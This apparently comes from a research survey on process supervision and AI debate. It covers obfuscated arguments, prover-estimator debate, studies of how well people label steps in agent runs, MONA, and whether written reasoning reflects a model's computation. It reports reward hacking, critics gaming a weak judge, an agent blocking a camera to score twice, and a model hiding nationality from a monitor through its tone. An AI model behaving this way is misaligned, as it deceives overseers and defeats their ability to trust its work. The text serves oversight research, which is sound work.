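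The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's proof. The judge sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't, and neither debater can show that any particular step is wrong.

Checking a sample of steps doesn't solve this. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, checking 50 at random finds the error 5% of the time. To find it 90% of the time, the judge would have to check 900. Random checks work much better on a robust argument, whose conclusion is false only if many steps are wrong. If at least 10% of the steps had to be wrong for the conclusion to be false, 50 random checks of an argument with a false conclusion would find a wrong step more than 99% of the time.

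The problem arises because people and AI systems often know that something is false for reasons unrelated to the argument in front of them. The test that shows RSA-2048 isn't prime doesn't search for factors, so it gives no clue about where a search would find them. A physicist who has solved many similar problems may be sure of an answer without being able to tell which line of someone else's derivation is wrong. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can support that confidence with an argument whose steps a layperson can check.

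A judge also can't just distrust long, delicate arguments, because honest arguments can be long and delicate too. When Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest arguments about physics, they had about 30 claims before half of the argument was complete. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable.

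The evidence that this is a common problem is limited. Barnes and Christiano concede that the prime-number example wouldn't defeat a debate, since an honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. Failing to find a mistake is then good evidence for the honest proof but not for the dishonest argument. They reported that they could construct harder cases for every physics question they were studying. But when a reader asked whether they had checked if other experts could find the flaws in these arguments, the reply was that nobody had done this systematically.

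### When the whole argument is on the page

In debate, the judge sees one path through an argument and nobody writes out the rest, whereas in process supervision a labeler or a PRM can in principle read every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, shows that this difference matters because if a system writes out every step in a form people can judge, an opponent can point to a wrong step and the judge needs to check only that one.

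Barnes and Christiano similarly say that if there is enough computing power to check every step, both debaters can write out their entire arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human judge can look for flaws. This is essentially process supervision with a PRM. Obfuscated arguments are therefore not a serious threat for the short mathematical solutions in PRM800K and similar datasets, at least as long as the labelers or the PRM can judge each step correctly.

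The difficulty returns when the full argument is too long to write. An AI system may use concepts that let it reason in a few large steps, each of which would take a person many small ones to follow. If each step of a 1,000-step argument needs another 1,000 steps to justify it, the version a person could check has a million steps. It might be impractical for the system to write all of them. Even if it could, a PRM would have to wrongly flag fewer than about one in ten million steps for sound arguments of that length to pass 90% of the time.

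A short argument can also contain a step that a labeler can easily read but can't judge, such as "RSA-2048 has no prime factor in this range." OpenAI's instructions for PRM800K tell labelers to reject any step that takes too long to verify, so they would reject this one. That rule keeps out the dishonest argument, along with every honest argument that relies on a step of the same difficulty.

Labelers who know from an answer key that a solution is wrong can end up in the honest debater's position. If the solution is very long, they may have to choose the step that looks most suspicious, which may not be the wrong one. Labelers without an answer key are worse off than the judge of a debate, because nobody tells them that the conclusion is false.

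*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a language model that drafts a law. Robert Moses, who held great power over building in New York for decades without being elected, wrote laws that gave him authority through a few key phrases, and the legislators who passed them didn't notice. They could read every clause, but to understand what a phrase would do, they had to know how it worked together with the rest of the law.

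Training against a PRM favors whatever arguments pass, and an argument whose flaw is hard to locate passes more often than one with an obvious mistake. A model could therefore learn to produce arguments with hard-to-locate flaws without planning to. The debaters in the 2020 experiments were people, so the results don't show how often trained models would do this.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the faulty step

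The most developed reply to this problem is a new form of debate, whose main idea is that someone who can't locate a flaw can still say how likely each part of the argument is to contain it. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) introduced the method for general readers, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version of the theory.

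The two AI systems have different jobs. The prover, called Alice, makes a claim and argues for it. The estimator, Bob, never has to find an error. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice states an answer, and Bob estimates the probability that it is right.
2. Alice breaks the claim into a small number of subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how they depend on one another.
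4. Alice says whether Bob's earlier estimate for the main claim was too high, too low or about right. If his new estimates imply a different value for the main claim, Alice gains when she has named the right direction and loses when she has named the wrong one.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats with that subclaim as the main claim.
6. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to settle directly, and the result replaces Bob's new estimates in the scoring.

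Bob's score is always the opposite of Alice's. The rewards also grow from round to round, so Bob loses more if he is caught late than he could have gained earlier by lying.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number like RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, because a product of two different primes has one prime factor below its square root. In the older form of debate, Bob would have to guess which claim is false, and he would be wrong nine times out of ten.

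Now Bob can say that each claim is 90% likely to be true and that exactly one is false. This is consistent with his certainty that the number isn't prime. If Alice picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, she is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1 each time. When she is wrong, she loses 0.9. Her average gain is zero unless she knows where the factor is.

High scores for single steps don't imply a high score for the whole argument. Here, each of the ten claims is 90% likely to be true, but the chance that all ten are true is zero. A PRM could express this if it scored each step on the assumption that the earlier ones were right. The scores would be 9/10, 8/9, 7/8 and so on down to 1/2 and then 0, so their product would be 0. A labeler or model that judged the ten claims separately would give each one 0.9. Multiplying those scores gives about 0.35, which is too high, and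 taking the lowest gives 0.9, which is far worse.

### What the guarantee requires

The method would be of little use if Bob could defeat true claims the same way. Suppose Alice has a correct proof that depends on all ten of its steps. A dishonest Bob could again say that each step is 90% likely to be right and that exactly one is wrong. His verdict on the proof is completely wrong, but his estimate for each step is off by only 0.1. With 1,000 steps, each estimate would be off by only 0.001, and Alice could hardly show that any of them was wrong.

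Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that Alice's argument be stable. Suppose every subclaim has a probability of at most ε of differing from the truth. The argument is ρ-stable if the verdict on the main claim then changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. If ρ is small, slight uncertainty about the subclaims can't make the main claim very uncertain.

Their example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favorable studies, or one sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong for the claim to fail. If Bob chose that quarter at random, each favorable study would have a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion would certainly fail, so ρ is 1 / 0.25 = 4. For a proof in which every step must hold, ρ equals the number of steps. A 100-step proof has a ρ of 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to certainty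 that one is wrong.

If the debate has d rounds of breaking claims down, an honest Alice with a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least

1 / ρ^(d+1).

If Alice instead gives the right answer on a share a of the questions, Bob can hold her average payoff to at most

a / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small number that Bob can reduce by using more computing power. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly as often as she can. The second result holds even if her argument is unstable or includes claims that nobody can check, so stability matters for whether honest arguments succeed and not for whether dishonest ones fail.

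A low ρ also means that training needs far fewer debates. If each claim has ten subclaims and the debate has three rounds, Bob would find a single flaw once in 1,000 debates by searching at random. With a ρ of 4, a useful training signal would appear on the order of once in 64 debates. With a ρ of 10, as in a proof that needs all ten parts at every level, the advantage disappears.

Alice must also be able to answer all of her own subclaims correctly, and Bob must know what Alice knows. When a reader asked what happens if Alice can see the flaw and Bob can't, Irving replied that the theory assumes two systems with the same methods and knowledge, such as two copies of one model. If Alice is much stronger, she may find arguments that Bob can't defend against. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the verdict in any particular debate could be wrong.

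The theorem's own history illustrates how hard it is to check a long argument. According to a footnote in the 2026 version, an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who are now co-authors found the error and corrected it.

### Does it solve the original problem?

In a comment on the 2025 post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. She had posed the problem as telling certain honest arguments from dishonest ones, and the new method rejects both kinds in the examples from her original post. She noted that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that requires every step to be correct. The corrected definition is more permissive than the one she was discussing because it lets doubt grow by a factor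 of ρ at each level, but it still doesn't help with long proofs.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept much of this. They suggest that questions may divide into those that depend on every part being exactly right, such as mathematical proofs, and those that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence, such as most scientific findings. A future system could require computer-checked proofs for the first kind and use prover-estimator debate for the second. This division is awkward for process supervision, because step labels have mostly been used in mathematics, where stable arguments are hardest to find.

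Stable arguments about evidence depend on the evidence being independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving explain that Alice can always construct a stable argument if each basic claim has enough independent support. They leave open whether people can tell if three pieces of evidence are independent. Three studies that used the same faulty dataset would look like three reasons for a conclusion, but they would all be wrong for the same reason.

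The result also depends on the person who judges the final claim. One commenter asked what would happen if people always rated claims with a negative tone as less likely. Irving answered that systematic bias of this kind could make the result unsafe even if people judged every branch of the argument, so the problem would exist even without debate. He called this a big issue. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges often sided with a debater whose case included a bias. Only 2 of the 8 judges who based their decision on inconsistencies sided with the biased debater, compared with 119 of the other 188. Eight people are too few to prove that looking for inconsistencies protects a judge. Recognizing a bias didn't seem to help, since 8 of the 13 responses that alluded to one still favored the biased side.

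The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body where Irving worked at the time, treats both problems as unsolved. Its paper *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things a safety argument based on debate would need.

### Attempts to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate. They used small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on questions about long passages of text, and larger commercial models in place of the human judge. The training didn't work. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, its probabilities didn't reliably improve, and the prover's reward remained near or below zero. The prover often broke a claim into subclaims that had little to do with it.

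Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that favor honesty in theory may not teach a model to be honest in practice. They don't see their results as refuting the theory, and their experiment was too limited to do so. They used small models and shallow debates. They also built no arguments with hidden flaws, so they didn't test obfuscation.

Simpler kinds of debate have produced better results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post from Google DeepMind, compares debate with training a single model on an AI judge's verdicts, using math problems with known answers. The single model's reward kept rising while its accuracy rose briefly and then fell, which means it was learning to fool the judge. Debate reduced this problem.

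*Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) reports a more mixed outcome from a mathematics experiment in which one model proposed a solution, another criticized it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The proposed solutions became more accurate during training. But the critic was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, and it learned to attack every solution, insisting in emotional language that sound ones were incomplete. In one version, it first agreed that a solution appeared correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions as a result. A stronger judge resisted for longer but also came to reject more correct solutions.

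## How well do people judge steps in open-ended tasks?

Suppose a city asks an AI system how likely it is that a new charge for driving into the center will cut car traffic by at least 10% within two years. The system looks for cities with similar charges, averages their results, adjusts for local differences and reports a probability. A labeler then has to judge each step.

The labeler has much less evidence for judging a step than someone checking algebra. The system could also have started from studies of how drivers respond to prices, or from a traffic model, so an unexpected step may still be a good one. Nobody will know the result for two years, and even then a single outcome can't show whether 70% was the right probability. The value of a step also depends on what the system does next. Looking up the capacity of the bus network is useful only if the system later estimates how many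 drivers could switch to buses.

People can still agree fairly well on steps like these if they have something written to compare them with. They agree less on where a piece of work went wrong, and even when they agree, they may be mistaken.

### Where does a step end?

Steps are harder to identify in open-ended tasks than in written mathematics, which comes in lines. In the traffic forecast, "find comparable cities" could be one step, or a dozen if each search, each page the system reads and each city it rejects counts separately. The problem is worse for agents, AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions such as searching the web or editing files. In *Annotrace*, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) present a tool for labeling runs, the full records of agents' attempts at tasks, and note that ordinary text-labeling tools don't represent steps. Their tool turns each run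 into a nested list, so that a search can be part of a larger step.

Some failures span several steps, whatever the step size. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates failures of operation, such as ignoring an explicit warning, from failures of strategy. In one of its examples, an agent in a text-based game keeps walking back and forth between the same two places. Each move is allowed and might be sensible once, but repeating them is a mistake. The dataset therefore gives a range of steps for each failure. Under first-error labeling, a labeler would have to decide at which return trip the repetition became a mistake.

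### From science questions to household instructions

Questions in science and logic are only slightly more open than those in mathematics, because most still have a known answer. For *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,595 AI-written solutions to such questions, averaging 13.7 steps. As in PROCESSBENCH, a language model first redrew the step boundaries. Three labelers then marked the first wrong step in each solution and explained their choice. Those who labeled science questions had degrees in the subject.

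If the three labelers disagreed, each saw the others' choices and reasons and could switch or write a rebuttal. They could switch again after reading the rebuttals. At the end, all three agreed on 76.4% of the solutions in the dataset. (The figures for the nine subjects average about 81%, so one of the published numbers is probably wrong.) The dataset excludes about 15% of solutions, which the researchers discarded because no two labelers agreed or because the labelers had accepted a solution with a wrong final answer.

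The 76.4% agreement is higher than PROCESSBENCH's 66% for mathematics, but it doesn't show that science is easier to judge, because the PROCESSBENCH labelers hadn't seen one another's reasons. Labelers who see those reasons may give in to a confident colleague, which raises agreement whether or not the colleague is right.

Within the sciences, agreement was highest in physics (87.2%) and lowest in biology (76.2%). About 44% of the errors in biology involved false outside knowledge, compared with 20% in physics. A labeler can find a slip in a formula by reading the solution, but to check a claim about cells, they have to know the fact or look it up. Outside knowledge can't fully explain the low agreement, though, because agreement was also only 76.2% on deductive puzzles, which were designed not to need any. The puzzle solutions were long, at 21 steps on average, which may have made them harder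 to judge, but problems that mixed several kinds of logic had the shortest solutions and the lowest agreement (72.0%).

In medicine, a step that is sound in general can be wrong for a particular patient. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) took correct reasoning about medical questions and had language models insert 14 kinds of error, such as removing a safety check or considering too few diagnoses. In one example, the altered reasoning includes a made-up result for AFP, a protein some tumors release. Later steps rely on that result, but the diagnosis is still correct.

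Eighty-six hospital physicians reviewed the material. For 1,000 cases, the researchers obtained a second, independent set of labels. The physicians agreed on 84.7% of 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.69, which is good for a task that requires so much judgment. But the errors had been inserted on purpose, which may make them easier to spot than those a model makes by itself. Errors were also common, making up about a third of the steps in the altered reasoning across the whole dataset.

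The physicians' corrections counted only if at least two of three language models supported them. The researchers removed the 1,600 cases, out of almost 15,000, that lacked this support. In some of those cases, the physician may have been right and the models wrong.

Everyday instructions are even more open-ended, because there are many ways to do most things and researchers can't carry out every procedure to see if it works. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) asked labelers to compare AI-written instructions with a procedure from the web and list any "critical failures", meaning flaws serious enough to prevent the goal or make the instructions unusable. One set of instructions for selling a share in an apartment had a critical failure because it left out the 30 days in which the co-owners may decide to buy the share. Suggesting a different message for a homemade gift didn't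 count as a critical failure.

In pilot studies with 300 judgments, alpha was only 0.273. Many labelers either treated every difference from the web procedure as critical or missed obvious failures because the instructions read smoothly. Chang and colleagues rewrote the training material, added borderline examples, and gave candidates a short test. They kept the three who understood the task best and had them judge 200 procedures.

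The researchers originally planned to look for the first failure, as in mathematics, but settled on judging whether the instructions contained any critical failure. Alpha was 0.593 for that question and 0.307 for the location of the first failure. The same people judged the same procedures for both, so the difference must come from the question and not from better training or selection.

Errors are so hard to locate partly because some of them are omissions, as in the incomplete proof about multiples of 3. One labeler might blame the step before the missing 30-day wait, while another might blame the step after it, which transfers the apartment too soon.

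Even this task was less open than most real requests for advice. The AI models had to write a fixed number of steps and use a given list of resources, and the researchers had removed creative tasks and any that required labelers to have special expertise. The labeling still cost $3,600 at an average of $28 an hour. If all of that was wages, each judgment of a list of 5 to 15 one-sentence steps took about 13 minutes.

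### Why the numbers don't form a ranking

It's tempting to line up 76.4%, 0.69 and 0.593 and conclude that agreement falls as tasks become more open. The studies measured different things:

| Task | What had to match | Judges and help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and logic (Sun and colleagues) | First wrong step | Three people, after exchanging reasons | 76.4% full agreement |
| Medicine (Zheng and colleagues) | Right or wrong, for every step | Physicians judging reasoning with inserted errors | 84.7%, kappa 0.69 |
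| Everyday procedures (Chang and colleagues) | Any critical failure in the whole procedure | Three selected people with a reference procedure | Alpha 0.593 |
| Everyday procedures (the same study) | First critical failure | The same people | Alpha 0.307 |

Percent agreement and chance-corrected measures such as kappa can differ greatly even for similar tasks. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts labeled every step taken by agents that use software tools and agreed 89.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.767. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people decided which of 17 kinds of error each agent run contained. They agreed 86.8% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.472. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 53% agreement in *AgentProcessBench* and 75% in *AlphaDiana*. The rate is presumably higher in *AlphaDiana* because most runs contain few of the 17 kinds of error.

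Kappa can fall when people agree more often. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), two people judged whether agents had completed computer tasks, then judged again after seeing an automatic system's scores and reasons. Their disagreements fell from 21 to 18, but kappa also fell, from 0.57 to 0.53.

Comparisons within a study are more informative. In the same experiment, people agreed less about whether an agent's process was good than about whether it had succeeded. Before they saw the automatic system's reasons, kappa for process was 0.45 or 0.36, depending on how the researchers scored it. Seeing the reasons didn't reduce the number of disagreements about process, which stayed at 28. For these tasks, steps were harder to judge than results, contrary to what advocates of process supervision had hoped.

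### Judging a search before it has finished

*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) labeled three kinds of steps from a system that answers questions by searching documents: searches, answers and pure reasoning, in which the system wrote down its thoughts without searching or answering. The language model QwQ-32B supplied the labels. To check them, the researchers had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judge 500 steps by the same rules.

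| Kind of step | Steps checked | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 200 | 91.0% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77.1% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 50 | 56.0% | 0.12 |

These judges were AI models, so the table doesn't show how well people would agree. In a separate check, members of the research team labeled the steps of 50 runs and agreed with QwQ-32B 84% of the time, but they didn't report that figure by kind of step. The table's kappa for reasoning steps is also imprecise because it is based on only 50 steps. Values from slightly below zero to about 0.4 would be plausible.

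The pattern still makes sense, because a judge can compare an answer with the documents the system found. For a search, the judge has to decide whether the query was specific and the results were relevant. A reasoning step counted as good only if it extracted useful information or identified missing information. Kim and colleagues attribute the low agreement to how subjective it is to decide whether a reasoning step adds something new and useful. That often depends on what the system does with the step.

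Kim and colleagues also kept the labels on steps that follow a mistake, because a system can recover from a poor search by trying another. A useless search may waste only a few seconds, whereas a wrong equation in mathematics usually spoils everything derived from it. Recovering from mistakes is one of the most valuable skills an agent can learn, and first-error labeling would discard the steps that show it.

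### Finding the decisive mistake in a failed run

In most research on people judging agents, the judges look for where a failed run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) covers 184 failures by systems in which several AI agents work together on questions that require web searches and other tools. Three experts looked for the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, with the later steps adjusted to fit.

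The experts spent 84 hours on this, or about 27 minutes per failure. To judge a web search, they sometimes had to visit the same websites to check whether the agent had missed the information or it wasn't there. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until everyone agreed. The final labels record a consensus, so we can't tell from them how often three people would have chosen the same step independently.

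Taken literally, the definition also usually makes the first error the decisive one. If every later step is correct too, fixing the first mistake would nearly always lead to success, even if the agent had soon repaired that mistake itself. But the experts were supposed to choose the most serious mistake, which is a different and more subjective task.

Agents repair many of their mistakes. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three people marked all the errors in 50 failed runs and found 381, more than seven per run. Only one error in each run was critical, meaning it caused the failure. The agents later repaired 62% of the others, and another 7% were never repaired but had no effect. For example, one agent counted four search results as two but never used the count. A labeler who stopped at the first error would often have marked one that didn't matter.

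Qi and colleagues then had three labelers look for the critical error in each of 486 other failed runs. In customer-service tasks and similar conversations, which averaged 29 steps, agreement was excellent, with a kappa of 0.91. In programming tasks, which averaged 120 steps, kappa was 0.67. Labelers had less to read in the shorter runs and clearer standards to apply, since nearly all the critical errors in those runs contradicted either the task's instructions or something that had already happened in the run.

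*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) offers a more practical definition for agents that use websites. Reviewers look for the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduces the agent's chance of finishing with the actions it has left. Harmless exploration doesn't count. This rule suits open-ended work better than asking whether a step was "correct", but the reviewer must estimate how the run would have continued.

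The high agreement in some other studies is partly due to AI assistance. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of programming agents, kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across labels, but both labelers had started from the same AI draft and could have accepted a plausible mistake in it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes Traverse, a dataset of runs with 20 to 200 steps. Its labelers saw the correct answer and several AI suggestions next to each run, though they had instructions to check every step independently. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), where failed runs averaged 65,000 tokens (usually words or parts of words), each run had a single labeler, who started from passages an AI model had picked out.

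Without such help, people would need far longer to read these runs. But when two people have seen the same suggestion, their agreement is weak evidence that either would have found the mistake alone.

People agree much more readily on whether an agent succeeded. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of labelers judged whether three agents had fully completed their computer tasks, and the labelers' agreement (kappa) was between 0.77 and 0.88. The labelers had a list of specific requirements to check, which most open-ended tasks lack.

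### Do the labels mark the step that mattered?

An agent's chance of success can be measured by letting it try again from the middle of a run. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for programming agents. They recreated the state of the agent's computer after a given step, let the agent continue many times from there, and used the task's own tests to count how often it succeeded. If V(t) is the probability of success after step t, then the loss at that step is

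loss(t) = V(t − 1) − V(t).

Suppose an agent solves a task half the time. In one failed run, its chance of success stays at 50% until step 21, when it settles on the wrong cause of a bug and its chance falls to 10%. It falls to zero at step 30, and an error message appears at step 40. Somebody reading the run might well mark step 40 as the mistake because the failure becomes visible there, even though the agent lost most of its chance at step 21.

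Shen and colleagues measured 47 failed runs in this way, with about 331 new attempts per run. A person with a background in software engineering labeled 30 of them, mixed with 10 successful runs, without knowing which had failed. The labeler found no mistake in 7 of the 30 failed runs and wrongly reported a mistake in one successful run. Of the 23 steps the labeler marked in failed runs, only 2 fell in the short stretch where the agent's chance of success dropped most. Three came earlier and 18 came later, including 10 after the agent had almost no chance left.

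Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring whether a person's labels for agents are right, and the labels did poorly. Four AI judges did no better, with only 7 of their 162 labels on the failed runs falling in the right stretch. Restarting the agent at the point identified from the measurements raised its expected success rate from 44% to 57%, but restarting it at the point a judge had labeled didn't help.

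The figure of 2 out of 23 may not hold as a general error rate, because there was only one human labeler and the researchers fully confirmed the location of the largest drop in just 13 of the 47 runs. The measurements also depend on the agent's habits. If an agent almost always misreads a certain file, its chance of success is already low before it opens the file, so the misreading lowers it only a little further. A labeler who marks the misreading has found a real mistake, but not a point where this agent's chance of success changed much.

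Checking whether labelers agreed couldn't have revealed the problem. The human labeler and an AI model working under the same conditions gave the same answer on half of the failed runs, and they agreed with each other more than either did with any other judge. When the researchers tested labeled steps directly, the agent's chance of success hadn't fallen at 5 of the human's 10 steps or at 9 of the model's 12. This test only works where a program can check whether the agent succeeded, so nobody could use it on the traffic forecast until the result was known.

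### MONA and the forecast of a step's value

MONA, the Google DeepMind method that removes a system's incentive to tamper with later feedback, relies on this kind of estimate. It replaces later rewards with approval, which is an overseer's forecast of how useful a step will be. The agent therefore learns to plan ahead only as far as the overseer can see why a step helps. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish multi-step cheating, in which several actions are needed together, from a single bad action that earns a high reward. MONA protects against multi-step cheating, but the only protection it offers against a single bad action is the overseer's judgment.

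Their grid game, Camera Dropbox, illustrates this. An agent should push one of two blocks into a hole, after which a camera sees the block and ends the game. An agent that first pushes a block in front of the camera can put both blocks in the hole and score twice. Blocking the camera earns nothing immediately, so an agent learns to do this only if training credits that move with the later points. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirms that ordinary reinforcement learning cheated this way in 91.5% of games, while MONA with perfect approval never did.

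MONA also prevented cheating in the programming and loan experiments, but we can learn little about human overseers from them, because AI models judged the tests and the loan summaries. In the grid game, a program computed the approval from a policy that already played as intended. The approval hardly seems to have mattered in the loan experiment. The researchers once reversed it by accident, so the agent trained in the ordinary way was rewarded for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information in its tone, as it had when the monitor penalized any mention.

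*Extending MONA* replaces the perfect overseer with an imperfect one that learned from data when to give approval. In small trial runs, the best version still never cheated, but it did what the researchers wanted in only 11.9% of games, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. The researchers think the agent was undertrained.

How much an overseer has to know depends on how the approval is produced. Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways, with different risks:

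- The overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves steps that would help. This is among the safest options, but the agent can't learn any plan that the overseer couldn't carry out.
- The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases.
- The overseer asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. The forecaster may then reward the wrong thing. Traders betting on the loan decisions might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and never mention the cheating.
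- The overseer finishes the task in a simulation and uses the result. An agent could learn to nudge the overseer into completing a plan that the overseer doesn't recognize as harmful.

How well people can judge a step also depends on its size. In a discussion under *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a post about the method, one participant said that if an action is as small as clicking a button, the overseer should judge perhaps 100 of them together. A single click has no visible purpose. But Farquhar and colleagues want steps to be safely smaller than anything that could do unacceptable harm. Some step size probably meets both requirements for ordinary office work, but there may be none for an agent that could do serious damage in a few clicks.

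Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most cheating and the method can reduce performance. It would become useful later, for agents whose plans people can't evaluate from the results.

### A forecast with no answer key

Across these studies, people judge steps most consistently when the question is narrow, the material they need fits into a few pages, and they can compare each step with a written rule, a source document or an earlier event. Judgment is harder when there are omissions or when a step's value depends on later choices. Most of the labelers also had a reference or knew that the work had failed, so their results are probably better than we could expect from people making forecasts.

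Suppose the system breaks the traffic forecast into five steps:

1. Read the city's current traffic counts.
2. Choose five cities that have introduced similar charges.
3. Average the fall in traffic in those cities.
4. Adjust the average because this city has few buses.
5. Turn the adjusted figure into a probability that traffic will fall by at least 10%.

A labeler can check step 1 against the city's data and step 3 with a calculator. Two careful people would almost always agree on both.

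Step 2 is much harder to judge, because the labeler has to know which cities are missing from the list. Say that traffic fell by 22%, 18%, 14%, 6% and 5% in the five cities, for an average of 13%. If the system had listed only the first three, the average would have been 18%, and a labeler who checked only the listed figures would have approved that list too. Labelers in Ought's film-review experiment similarly overlooked missing evidence.

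In step 4, most people would agree that the estimate should go down because a shortage of buses makes it harder for drivers to switch, but they would have no way to tell by how much. Lowering it by 2 points leaves 11%, just above the city's target, and lowering it by 6 leaves 7%, well below it. A labeler asked only whether the step is reasonable could approve either adjustment. The probability in step 5 would then depend mainly on the size of the adjustment, which the labeler wasn't asked to judge.

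Step 2 would be easier to judge if the system stated its rule for choosing cities before it looked at their results. The rule might be to include all cities of a certain size that have had a charge for at least two years. The labeler could then check the list against the rule. For step 4, several labelers could write down their own adjustments before seeing the system's. If their figures ranged from 2 to 6 points, approval of this step would mean very little. Even if they all wrote 2, the project would need many similar forecasts with known results to find out whether labelers' adjustments are any good.

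## Is the written step the reasoning that produced the answer?

Even a labeler who never made a mistake could reward the wrong thing, because the labeler judges text and the model may have reached its answer in a way the text doesn't show. Uesato and colleagues warned of this in 2022 and thought it mattered most where a model might deceive people. They exempted only strictly modular systems, which pass written results from one part to the next.

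The false sentence "there are 2 days in a day" in the earlier face mask solution can hardly be why the model multiplied by two. The model probably took the 2 from the question and attached a garbled explanation. A labeler would be right to reject the sentence but would learn nothing from it about how the model chose the calculation. A sensible sentence attached to a bad calculation would be more worrying, because no labeler would object to the sentence.

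Still, there is good reason to expect the written steps to matter on hard problems. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only a limited amount of computation at once, so it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. If it needs a number it wrote earlier, the written step is part of the reasoning. On an easy problem, the model may not need the written steps.

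### What happens when somebody changes a step

Researchers can test whether a step matters by altering or removing it and seeing whether the answer changes. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there.

A problem might ask how many meters a runner covers in a week by doing three 60-meter sprints, three times a week. A correct solution calculates 3 × 60 = 180 and then 3 × 180 = 540. Jia and Mu usually alter a number by doubling it and adding 3, which would turn 180 into 363. If the model then answers 1,089, it has followed the altered step. If it answers 540, it has either corrected the step or ignored it.

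The table shows how often three small models ended with a wrong answer after such a change. The DeepSeek model had special training in reasoning.

| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

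Gemma followed altered steps more often on questions it found harder. It normally answered 86.5% of GSM8K questions correctly, but 57.9% of BIG-Bench Hard questions. The DeepSeek model fits this pattern less closely, and it recovered from most errors on all three sets.

The rows also differ in the kind of change, since Jia and Mu altered numbers in GSM8K and inserted false statements in the other two sets. They therefore tested the missing combinations on Gemma. False statements misled it on 6.5% of attempts in GSM8K, while altered numbers misled it on 64.5% of attempts at a hard set of arithmetic problems. Adding 1 to a number in those problems had as large an effect as doubling it.

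Two labelers checked 500 of Gemma's continuations. They agreed on 97.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.93, and always agreed on whether the final answer was wrong. The scoring program had misread some answers in BIG-Bench Hard. Among 25 randomly sampled continuations from that set, the program counted 11 as wrong and the labelers counted 6. The 40.9% in the table is therefore probably too high, although BIG-Bench Hard still had the highest error rate of the three sets under the labelers' verdicts.

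These results are awkward for process supervision, because the written steps matter most on problems that are hard for the model. If those problems are hard for people too, labelers will judge the steps less reliably, as they did in PROCESSBENCH. The best problems for process supervision are hard for the model and easy for the labeler. GSM8K problems were like that in 2022, when DeepMind's model, given a few worked examples and one attempt per problem, got 54.3% of the answers wrong. As models improve, there will be fewer such problems. But Jia and Mu didn't test large models, so we can't tell how far the pattern extends.

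Their method also can't show whether a trace describes what happened inside the network. A model that ignores the altered 363 may have multiplied 3 × 60 × 3 internally, as its original solution described. A model that follows a written step may have produced that step because of factors missing from the trace.

### What readers infer from a trace

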